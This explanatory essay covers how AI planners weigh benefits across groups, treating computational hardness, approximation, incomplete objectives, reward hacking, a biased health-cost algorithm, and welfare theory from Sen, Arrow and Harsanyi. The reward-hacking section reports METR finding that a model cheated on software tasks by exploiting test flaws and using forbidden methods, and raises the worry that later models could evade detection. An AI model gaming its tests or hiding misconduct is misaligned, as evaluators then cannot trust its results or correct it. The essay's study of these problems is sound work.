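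With two kinds of goods, the total welfare rule is easy to compute and the rule with p = 0.99 is NP-hard, although the two will often recommend similar divisions. Maximin, which gives the most weight to the worst-off of any rule in the family, is also easy to compute. The difficulty of computing a rule is therefore a poor guide to how much weight it gives the worst-off.

Nguyen and Elbassioni also consider the case in which all parties have identical values but there is no limit on the number of parties or kinds of goods. This problem is strongly NP-hard for maximin and for every fixed finite rational p below 1. It therefore stays hard even when all the values are small numbers, so a planner can't rely on recording totals as in the two-district case.

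### What an approximation can guarantee

A common reply to such results is that a machine only needs an option close to the best one. Nguyen and Elbassioni's preprint supports this reply. If the number of kinds of goods is fixed, then for maximin and every fixed rational p there is a method that comes as close to the best welfare as the planner likes. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the input and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall as a fraction of the best welfare. If the number of kinds of parties is fixed, there is a method for every finite rational p below 1 whose running time is polynomial for any chosen ε but may grow very quickly as ε shrinks.

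Without limits on the kinds of goods or parties, the guarantees are much weaker. According to the same preprint's survey of earlier work, a fast method by Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish guarantees about 69 per cent of the best Nash welfare for additive values, and guaranteeing more than about 94 per cent is NP-hard. For maximin, guaranteeing more than half of the best result is NP-hard, and the share that known polynomial-time methods guarantee shrinks as the number of goods grows.

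Bebchuk shows that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best Nash welfare, even a millionth, when all parties but one have additive values and the remaining party's values are supermodular. Values are supermodular if a good is worth at least as much to a party that already has more goods. A dialysis machine, for example, is worth more to a clinic that has a trained nurse.

The proof starts from a network in which every point has three links. The task is to choose as few points as possible so that every link touches a chosen point. The yes-or-no version of this problem is known to be NP-complete. Bebchuk turns each point into three goods and each link into a party that wants only two goods, one from each of its ends. A final, greedy party wants complete sets of three. Nash welfare is zero if anyone gets nothing, so every link's party must receive a good, which breaks up the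 set at one of the link's ends. The points with broken sets therefore touch every link. Each set left whole multiplies the greedy party's value by an enormous factor, so a division that breaks up even one set too many falls below the guaranteed fraction. Any method that met the guarantee would therefore find the smallest group of points that touches every link.

For a network of four points and a guarantee of one half, that factor is slightly more than 8⁴ × 2⁷ = 524,288. A clinic's need for equipment does not grow by a factor of half a million with each complete set. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all supermodular values, but one may still be possible when goods reinforce each other only mildly.

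### Hard cases and ordinary ones

NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, and a simple method may do well on the inputs that occur in practice. One such method assigns goods from most to least valuable, each to the party that has less so far. It divides the six pieces of equipment optimally, giving each district a total of 5. For goods worth 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4, its result is slightly worse than the best division. Each district first gets a 5 and a 4, and the last 4 goes to either, so the poorer district ends with 9. The best division gives one district both 5s and the other all three 4s, which leaves the poorer district with 10.

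The planner can sometimes judge how close its plan is to the best one without knowing the best one. The five goods are worth 22 in total, so the poorer district can never get more than 11. A result of 9 is therefore at least about 82 per cent of the best possible, and in fact it is 90 per cent. This bound applies only to this case, but the planner needs no more than that to assess its plan here. It is harder to judge this in problems with causal networks and hidden facts, because a machine that predicts wrongly may also be wrong about how good its plan is.

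Another approach is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that is good enough. In a moral version, an action only has to be permissible. Stenseke objects that someone must then justify where to draw the line. Meeting a threshold can also still be hard to compute. For example, deciding whether any division gives each district at least half is the partition problem. Satisficing saves work when good options are plentiful. If one package in 1,000 is good enough, a planner that tries packages at random will need about 1,000 attempts on average, but if only one in a billion is, it may as well search them all.

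Stenseke and Balkenius compared three strategies in a small simulation with ten situations, each offering several actions whose values ranged from −40 to +40 and were initially unknown to the agents. The first agent tried every action, then compared all the results each time it had to decide. The second, a satisficing agent, accepted any known action with a positive value. The third explored like the first but saved the best action it found for each situation as a rule. The satisficing agent was much faster than the first but settled for worse results. The agent with saved rules reached the best results with a twentieth of the first agent's computation.

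The rules took so little computation because the same ten situations kept recurring unchanged. A situation that can vary in 30 yes-or-no respects has more than a billion versions, and a complete list of rules would need an entry for each. The agents also learned that an action was worth −40 by taking it. As Stenseke and Balkenius say, this kind of exploration suits situations in which no action has a devastating consequence.

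### Rules and groups as shortcuts

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats ethical theories as ways of reducing computation. On its account, a rule-based ethic does this by excluding options before the machine compares them. If a rule forbids ten of the 30 clinic measures, only 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 packages remain, about a thousandth of the original number. The paper models virtue ethics as a learned habit that picks an action without looking ahead, so the machine does most of the computation during training.

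Banning individual measures makes the search easier, but rules such as "adopt at least one of these three" and "never combine these two" can make it NP-hard to find any package that satisfies them all. Kanwal and colleagues also note that the set of permitted options shrinks as a machine considers more people and a longer future, and may end up empty.

In their model, a machine with a fixed budget has to trade the detail of its picture against the distance it looks ahead. In the simplest version, when most of the budget goes on prediction, distinguishing twice as many people and relationships roughly halves the number of steps it can predict. They illustrate both kinds of saving with an invented social network of five accounts: two extremists, two moderates and a connector. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation but cause resentment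 that fades slowly. The scores are negative because they measure harm:

| Steps the moderator looks ahead | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead sanctions all three accounts because it doesn't foresee the backlash, and loses about 0.32 in the long run. A moderator that looks far ahead but saves effort by treating the extremists and the connector as one group makes the same mistake. It must treat everyone in a group alike, so it cannot sanction the extremists without also sanctioning the connector. This happens because its categories are too coarse, even though the welfare function is correct.

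### Who bears the error?

An approximation guarantee usually limits the loss in the objective as a whole, without limiting what any particular group can lose. Suppose the clinic planner is searching the billion packages for the highest total welfare, and the best package gives the same benefits as plan P. The planner stops as soon as it has at least 97.5 per cent of the best total. Both of these packages qualify:

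| Package | Mean benefit in A (80 people) | Mean benefit in B (20 people) | Total welfare | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 1 | 820 | 100% |
| A loses a little | 9.75 | 1 | 800 | 97.6% |
| B loses everything | 10 | 0 | 800 | 97.6% |

Residents of A would hardly notice the first error, while the second would leave B with no benefit. B contributes only 20 of the 820 points, so a planner can ignore the district and still come within 2.5 per cent of the best total. This can happen even when the best plan treats everyone equally. If 1,000 patients could each gain 10 points and ten of them have a rare disease, a plan that helps everyone else fully but does nothing for those ten still achieves 99 per cent of the best total.

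A fairer objective does not necessarily solve this. Of the three original plans, Q has the highest Nash welfare if each resident receives their district's mean benefit. Its Nash welfare, the geometric mean of benefit over all 100 residents, is 8^0.8 × 3^0.2, or about 6.6. A guarantee of 69 per cent allows this to fall to about 4.5. If A keeps its 8 points, B's benefit can then drop from 3 to 3 × 0.69⁵, or about 0.47. District B would lose 84 per cent of its benefit even though the guarantee limits the loss in Nash welfare to 31 per cent, and members of a smaller group could lose even more.

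With maximin, an approximation guarantee protects every group. Plan R has the highest minimum of the three plans, 6, so a method guaranteed to achieve at least half the best minimum would give every district at least 3. But no known fast method guarantees a fixed fraction of the best minimum unless there are few kinds of goods or parties. Approximation is therefore least dependable for maximin, the objective under which it would most protect small groups.

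The planner could instead approximately maximise total welfare subject to a minimum benefit for each district. A minimum of 1 for district B rules out the package that leaves B with nothing, and any remaining error can only reduce benefits above the minimum. Finding a package that meets every minimum can itself be NP-hard, for example when two parties must each get half. Checking a package is much easier, because once the planner has predicted its effects, it can compute each district's benefit in a single pass. It can then continue the search if one district would bear most of the loss.

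## What happens to interests that the objective leaves out?

A planner that searches badly can neglect district B even when its objective counts B's residents, but if the objective leaves them out, a better search makes the neglect worse. Suppose the clinic planner counts only the mean benefit in district A, perhaps because only A's clinics keep electronic records. It ranks the original plans P, Q and R in the same order as total welfare does, so anyone who checked its choices among them against total welfare would find nothing wrong.

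Now add plan Z, which closes B's clinic and moves the staff to A:

| Plan | Mean benefit in A | Mean benefit in B | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 820 |
| Z | 10.1 | 0 | 808 |

The planner switches to Z, which gives A 1 per cent more and leaves B with nothing. A planner that compares a handful of packages may never come across Z, but one that searches a billion is much more likely to, because any package that takes something from B and gives A slightly more scores higher.

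### A model of incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem mathematically. In their model, the state of the world consists of several attributes that a person values, and a machine changes the state. They assume that:

- the person's utility rises with every attribute;
- all the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall;
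- the machine's objective rises with the attributes it names, but omits at least one;
- the machine keeps raising its score towards the highest value that the resource limit allows.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the objective omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

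Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers name only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. The machine might then move through these states:

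| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Machine's score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The machine reaches the best possible state, with all four values at 5, but continues because its score is still rising. In the last step, its score rises by 0.14 points while people lose 1.86.

A further theorem gives the condition under which such losses have no limit. For every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a bounded set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each further unit of a good adds less utility than the last. Fully optimising an incomplete objective can then push utility down to any level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.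 B's benefit is 0 under plan Z, so total welfare drops by only 12 points. If the planner could also take away B's ambulances and its only pharmacy, it might find a plan with benefits (10.2, −15), which has a total of 516 and a higher score than Z.

The model also assumes that goods included in the objective compete for resources with those it omits. But vaccinating A's residents may also protect B's, in which case a planner that optimises only for A's benefit would help B too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a single person's preferences and leave combining several people's preferences to later work. Their result applies to the two districts only if we treat each district's benefit as an attribute that one evaluator values.

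### When two objectives can disagree

A machine that raises its score at the expense of what its designers wanted is reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

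J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

P and Z fit this definition, since the A-only objective ranks Z higher and total welfare ranks P higher. Over P, Q and R alone, the two objectives agree and the pair is unhackable. But they disagree if the planner may also choose lotteries. A 0.49 chance of P and a 0.51 chance of R gives A an expected 7.96 points, with an expected total welfare of 707.8. Q gives A 8 points, with a total of 700, so the A-only objective ranks Q above the lottery and total welfare ranks Q below it.

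Skalse and colleagues' main theorem shows how general this is. It applies when there are finitely many situations and actions, rewards are Markov, and the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every slight variation in that policy's probabilities of taking each action. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the result, because that set also contains an open set.

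With finitely many policies, an objective can leave something out and still be safe. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the objective includes only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true ranking. If it includes only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning both is worth more. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on a finite set of policies, every reward function has another that ranks the policies differently without reversing any preference or valuing them all the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this theorem, which fails in the degenerate case where the policies' visit counts (how often each policy leads to each action in each situation) all lie on one line.

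The same paper extends the theory to errors in prediction. A planner whose objective counts B fully may still choose Z if it wrongly predicts that B's residents will travel to A's clinics. The paper proves that on any set of policies containing an open set, any two models of the environment rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them predicts the same value for every policy. Even when the set of policies is finite, there may be no two differing models that avoid such a reversal.

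A hackable pair does not mean that hacking will occur, because the theorem counts a reversal even between two policies that no machine would ever learn. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser one from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to objectives that correlate with the true reward. Under this definition, hacking occurs when the policy with the highest score does worse, by the true reward, than a reference policy such as current practice. B is therefore protected only as far as the true reward protects it. If the true reward is total welfare and the clinic service now uses P, switching to Z is hacking, because the total falls from 820 to 808. If the service now uses Q, with a total of 700, switching to Z is not hacking, although B loses all 3 of its points.

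### From game scores to current models

Early evidence came mostly from games and simulations. In 2016, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which training at first raised both the score and the true reward, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the score kept rising. In some of these experiments the score came from a learned reward model, and in others the researchers had written it by hand. The 2022 experiments found reward hacking in five of nine settings. At the time, Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

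The problem still occurs in more recent systems. In Singh and colleagues' game, agents killed harmless animals, whose lives did not count towards the score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same kind of problem in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of software tasks, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

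The model's cheating made its ability hard to measure. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled human, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

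This does not show how often the model would cheat in ordinary use, since METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect the rate. METR also tested the finished model, so the result does not show which training reward, if any, led it to cheat. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### A health programme that predicted cost

A system that only makes predictions can also harm people whose interests its objective omits, even if it doesn't exploit loopholes. Many American health systems offer extra care, such as a dedicated team of nurses, to patients with complex needs, and choose these patients partly with commercial risk scores. The industry estimates that such scores are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used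 system. Its designers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year.

The researchers obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

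The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The bias came from the difference between needing care and receiving it. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. They suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An illness that led to no spending did not raise a patient's score, so the objective left out unmet need.

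The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7 per cent Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the algorithm that predicted cost.

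The records came from one hospital, and a count of chronic conditions is only a rough measure of health. Doctors, as well as the score, influenced who joined the programme. After the study, the researchers offered to help remove bias from other health care algorithms for free, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

### Adding terms and limiting the search

The missing interest can be added to the objective, but a small weight may not protect it. If the planner scores each plan by A's mean benefit plus 0.11 times B's, P scores 10.11 and Z scores 10.1, so it chooses P again. A plan that gave A 10.12 and B nothing would still beat both. Maximising total welfare would mean weighting B's mean by 0.25, and then A would have to gain more than 0.25 points to make up for B's loss. A constraint that B must get at least 1 point would instead rule out Z however much A gained. *Expected Utilitarianism*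 suggests using constraints in this way, as what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called devices for countering specific evils.

To account for an interest, the designer has to know about it and be able to measure it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts, since both have to turn their intentions into workable terms. A contract rarely covers every circumstance, and an objective is likely to have gaps for similar reasons.

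Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a rule that requires the machine to leave unchanged everything its objective omits, so nobody has to produce a complete list. Any rise in the machine's score is then a real gain, provided that the objective values the named attributes correctly. But in the recommendation example, the rule prevents all progress. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the squares of the other two values can add up to at most 2, so utility stays at 16 when it could reach 20. The rule also preserves existing neglect. If B has no clinic today, the planner follows the rule by never building one. The rule is also hard to implement, because the set of things the machine must not affect is large and unknown.

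Another approach is to search less thoroughly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit the available policies, limit the optimisation, or give up optimising rewards altogether. They mention one proposal, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary options. Suppose managers would normally consider 100 plans, and the one with the highest score is like Z. A maximiser always chooses it, but a quantilizer that picks from the top ten chooses it only 10 per cent of the time. However, the quantilizer often passes over the best plan when the objective is sound, and it offers little protection if the ordinary options already neglect B.

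### Keeping the objective open to revision

A planner could also remain uncertain about its objective. Suppose it assigns a probability of 30 per cent to B counting, with a weight of 0.25, and 70 per cent to only A counting. P's expected score is then 10 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 10.075. Z scores 10.1 in either case, so the planner still chooses Z.

Uncertainty helps more if the planner can ask whether B counts. If the answer is yes, it will choose P and score 10.25; otherwise it will choose Z and score 10.1. Its expected score is 0.3 × 10.25 + 0.7 × 10.1 = 10.145, so asking is worth up to 0.045 points. But a planner that is certain B doesn't matter has no reason to ask, so uncertainty protects only interests that the designer has included as possibilities.

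People can also revise the objective as the machine works, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can fail. If the machine may sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, the best guarantee people can get comes from switching it off at once. The result is better if the machine is assumed to lower omitted attributes only as far as its gains require. People should then include in the objective the attributes in which a little more of the shared resource would currently add most to utility. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement until all four values reach 5, when people should stop the machine. This requires that the machine not change the world faster than people can react or hinder them from changing its objective.

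The machine reaches the best state if people revise its objective in stages and it keeps every attribute they haven't named fixed. At each stage, people name the two attributes in which the resource currently adds most and least to utility. They could start with revenue and diversity, which the machine would move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, raising utility from 16 to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being would raise it to 20.

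All of this depends on people noticing what happens to the omitted attributes. In the health programme, cost records alone showed almost no bias, and researchers found the bias only by comparing the scores with patients' illnesses. Harm may also become harder to see as systems improve. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, much of which was overt. METR could become more worried if future models showed far less such misconduct, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

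## Can benefits to different groups be measured on one scale?

Even with district B included in the objective, the planner must still decide how much a point of benefit in B is worth compared with a point in A. The clinic example has so far assumed they are equal. That assumption is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about how one person's gain compares with another's, and people's choices alone cannot confirm it.

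Suppose the hospital patient decides for herself whether to go home, with the same utilities as before. Going home has an expected utility of 4 and staying has 5, so she stays. If we multiply all her utilities by ten, the expected utilities become 40 and 50, and she still stays. Multiplying by any positive number leaves all her choices unchanged. A second patient who always chooses as she does might care ten times as much about everything, or a tenth as much, and we couldn't tell from their choices between lotteries.

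In the clinic example, the winning plan depends on the multiplier. The lower half of this table records B's benefit in units ten times smaller, so B's figures are ten times larger. Nash welfare is again the geometric mean over all 100 residents.

| Plan | Benefit per person (A, B) | Total welfare | Lowest benefit | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (10, 1) | 820 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Q | (8, 3) | 700 | 3 | 6.6 |
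| R | (6, 6) | 600 | 6 | 6.0 |
| P, smaller unit for B | (10, 10) | 1,000 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Q, smaller unit for B | (8, 30) | 1,240 | 8 | 10.4 |
| R, smaller unit for B | (6, 60) | 1,680 | 6 | 9.5 |

The best plan changes from P to R under total welfare and from R to P under maximin, although nothing has changed for any resident. Under Nash welfare, Q is best both times, because the new unit multiplies every plan's Nash score by the same factor, 10^0.2, or about 1.58.

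### Which comparisons each rule needs

The economist Amartya Sen developed a framework for sorting rules by the comparisons they require, which he describes in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999). A "social welfare functional" takes everyone's utility function and ranks the options. An invariance condition specifies which changes to the utility numbers carry no information, and the ranking must stay the same under all of them.

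| Change that must not affect the ranking | What one can still compare | Rule that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each person | Differences between people's gains and losses | Total welfare |
| Apply the same increasing curve to everyone's utilities | Levels: who is better off than whom | Maximin |
| Multiply each person's utilities by a separate positive number | Proportional changes from each person's own zero | Nash welfare |

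*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) explains the first two rows. Adding people's utilities requires a common unit, but not a common zero point. Maximin needs comparable levels of utility to identify the worst-off person, and the size of anyone's gain is irrelevant.

Moving the zero point of B's scale can change which plan ranks first. Adding 1 to all of B's original scores makes the plans (10, 2), (8, 4) and (6, 7). Total welfare still ranks P first and maximin still ranks R first, but Nash welfare switches from Q to P, by 7.2 to 7.0. (Adding 10 instead would make A the worse-off district under every plan, and maximin would switch to P.) A designer who uses Nash welfare therefore has to define zero, perhaps as having no clinic, having the present service or being dead, and each definition can lead to a different plan. Nash welfare also involves a comparison between people,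 because it treats doubling one person's benefit as equal to doubling anyone else's.

Taking the logarithm of every original score applies the same transformation to everyone. Maximin still picks R, because the order of the scores has not changed. Maximising total welfare now picks Q instead of P, because summing the logarithms ranks options by the product of their original scores, and Q has the largest product.

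A planner may not need a precise exchange rate between the districts. Sen gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from burning Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of all the other Romans, even if nobody can put their utilities on an exact common scale. Sen calls this partial comparability. In the clinic example, P has the highest total as long as a point in B is worth less than 3.2 points in A. Officials who are sure only that a point in B is worth between 0.5 and 2 points in A can therefore choose P to maximise total welfare. If they think it is worth between 1 and 5, they can rule out Q, which never has the highest total, but they cannot decide between P and R.

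### What happens when only rankings count

In the 1930s many economists came to reject interpersonal comparisons as unscientific. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", wrote Lionel Robbins in 1938. Without comparisons, social choice has to start from each person's ranking of the options, much as an election does. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this leaves very little room. His theorem, in the version of 1963, concerns a finite group of at least two people and at least three options. It states that no rule for turning the people's rankings into a social ranking meets all four of these conditions:

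- Unrestricted domain: whatever rankings people have, the rule gives a complete and transitive social ranking.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the social ranking places x above y.
- Independence: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

Majority voting violates the first condition. If three groups of equal size rank the plans P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. Sen notes that such cycles are likely when people divide a cake and each person wants only a larger share. Districts competing for a budget are in a similar position.

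Awarding points by rank avoids cycles but violates independence. Suppose a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. If three people rank the plans P-Q-R and two rank them Q-R-P, Q wins with 7 points against 6 for P. If those two people move R to last place, P wins with 8 points against 7, although nobody has changed their mind about P and Q.

Rankings don't show how much each group gains or loses. Suppose district A ranks three plans P-Q-R and district B ranks them R-Q-P. Choosing R over P might mean slightly longer waits in A and insulin for diabetics in B, or it might mean that diabetics in A lose their insulin and waits in B get slightly shorter. The rankings are the same either way, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike.

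Measuring strength of preference does not avoid Arrow's result if each person's scale remains separate. Independence requires the rule to rank two options using only people's utilities for those two. By changing the unit and zero of a person's scale, we can turn the higher of any two different utilities into 1 and the lower into 0, so only their order carries information. Sen had shown by 1970 that Arrow's result therefore extends to such utilities. Comparing levels of utility between people is enough to avoid the result, even without comparing differences, and allows rules such as maximin. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that richer information about well-being is the most promising way to avoid it. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, is less optimistic, finding that even when both levels and differences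 are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi approached the problem through risk. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, published in 1955, he argued that anyone who accepts a few principles about lotteries must evaluate outcomes by a sum of individual utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises for a fixed population:

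1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that a weighted sum represents the overall ranking:

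U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for outcome x, and every weight aᵢ is positive. The first two premises imply that the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their utilities, both for each person and overall. For other probabilities, it is the probability-weighted average. The third premise implies that overall utility depends only on the individual utilities. A function of the individual utilities that preserves all these averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

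If the clinic figures are utilities of this kind and each district counts as one person, the premises imply that Q is not the best option. The earlier lottery between P and R, with a 55 per cent chance of P, gives both districts more on average than Q does, so it is better than Q by the third premise. By the second premise, a lottery cannot be better than both of its possible outcomes, so at least one of P and R is also better than Q.

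Someone who still wants Q has to reject one of the premises. The third is the most vulnerable because it is based only on people's prospects before the lottery, not on how they end up. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality of well-being matters in itself has a principled reason to reject it. The second premise is also open to the fairness objection about tossing a coin for a single dose.

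The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's results hold under risk, where the probabilities are given, but do not extend to uncertainty, where people may have different beliefs. Suppose both districts support moving a clinic to their border because each believes a new railway station will be on its side. At least one is wrong about the station, so their agreement is weak evidence that moving the clinic is best.

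### Weights that the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. If we multiply B's utilities by ten and divide B's weight by ten, the overall ranking stays the same. A planner that gives A's mean a weight of 80 and B's a weight of 20 chooses P with the first set of clinic figures and R with the second. Both choices are consistent with all three premises. Greaves, who otherwise defends Harsanyi, accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism.

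One way to get equal weights is to assume anonymity, meaning that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. This assumption is clear only if the utilities are already on a common scale. Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. In the clinic example, the observer has a 0.8 chance of living in A, so P has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 and R has a value of 6. But to use these figures, the observer must already know that 6 points are worth as much to a resident of B as to a resident of A.

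Harsanyi accepted that such comparisons rest on judgements about other people's minds. He proposed an "extended utility function", the same for everybody, which takes a person's circumstances and psychological characteristics as inputs, so two people alike in both would have the same utility. He admitted that we know very little about this function and are especially likely to misjudge people from very different cultural and social backgrounds. If the planner's designers all live in district A, their estimates for district B may therefore be the least reliable.

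### Is it a sum of welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised another objection, which applies even if the weights are right. The utilities in the theorem describe how a person ranks lotteries, and they may not measure how well off the person is. Suppose the original clinic scores measure well-being, but residents are so cautious that they value an even chance of 10 or 1 no more than a guaranteed 3.2. Their utilities for decisions under risk could then be the logarithms of the scores. If all residents have equal weight, Harsanyi's sum is highest for Q, although total well-being is highest for P. Adding up the logarithms looks like prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

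Harsanyi replied that Sen was only refusing to call the sum utilitarian. Greaves defends Harsanyi more fully, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" were too imprecise to determine how to measure the gap between two lives, even if they determined which life was better. She compares this with asking whether one cubic package is "twice as big" as another, which could refer to its width, the area of a face or its volume. On her account, Harsanyi chose one legitimate way to make "well-being" precise and then showed that a weighted sum follows.

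Others have replied by trying to strengthen the mathematics. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) add assumptions to the aggregation theorem to give its conclusion a utilitarian interpretation. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, examines a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark agrees that the reply identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not think it succeeds as a normative argument.

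The dispute makes little practical difference to a designer who accepts all three premises. The planner should maximise a weighted sum of the utilities that describe people's rankings of lotteries, whatever we call them. The objection matters more to someone who wants to use the theorem to prove that we should add up well-being, because they need an independent reason to equate these utilities with well-being.

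### Money, health and a scale from 0 to 1

In practice, designers choose a scale and treat equal amounts on it as equal benefits. They often use money, measuring a benefit by what people would pay for it. If a resident of A earns £60,000, a resident of B earns £15,000 and each would give up 1 per cent of their income for a nearer clinic, the planner records £600 for A and £150 for B. This scale therefore favours richer people. The designer could count each of B's pounds four times, but choosing that multiplier again means comparing benefits between people. Actual spending can also mislead, as it did in the health programme that used medical costs to measure need.

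Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poorer health counts for less. If people regard ten years with a condition as equivalent to seven years in full health, each year with the condition counts as 0.7. This scale gives a healthy year the same value for rich and poor people. However, it favours people with many years ahead of them and people whom treatment can restore to full health. Saving someone who will then live ten healthy years is worth 10 QALYs, while saving someone who will live ten years with a permanent condition rated at 0.7 is worth only 7. QALYs also leave out benefits other than health, such as the working hours a carer gets back.

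A designer can also stretch everyone's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Units and zero points then no longer matter, and both versions of the clinic figures give the same result:

| Plan | A's scaled utility | B's scaled utility | Total over 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 48 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 20 |

But the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add plan S, which would close A's hospital and leave A with −10 and B with 1. Nobody would choose S, since it is far worse than P for A and no better for B. Yet adding it widens A's scale from 4 points to 20, so A's scaled utilities for P, Q and R become 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The totals are now 80 for P, 80 for Q and 84 for R, and the planner switches from P to R. This violates Arrow's independence condition, and anyone who controls the list could manipulate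 the choice by adding options like S.

The 0-to-1 scale favours people with little at stake. If the choice of plan affects only the comfort of the waiting room for A's residents but determines whether B's residents get insulin, each resident's best option still counts as 1 and their worst as 0.

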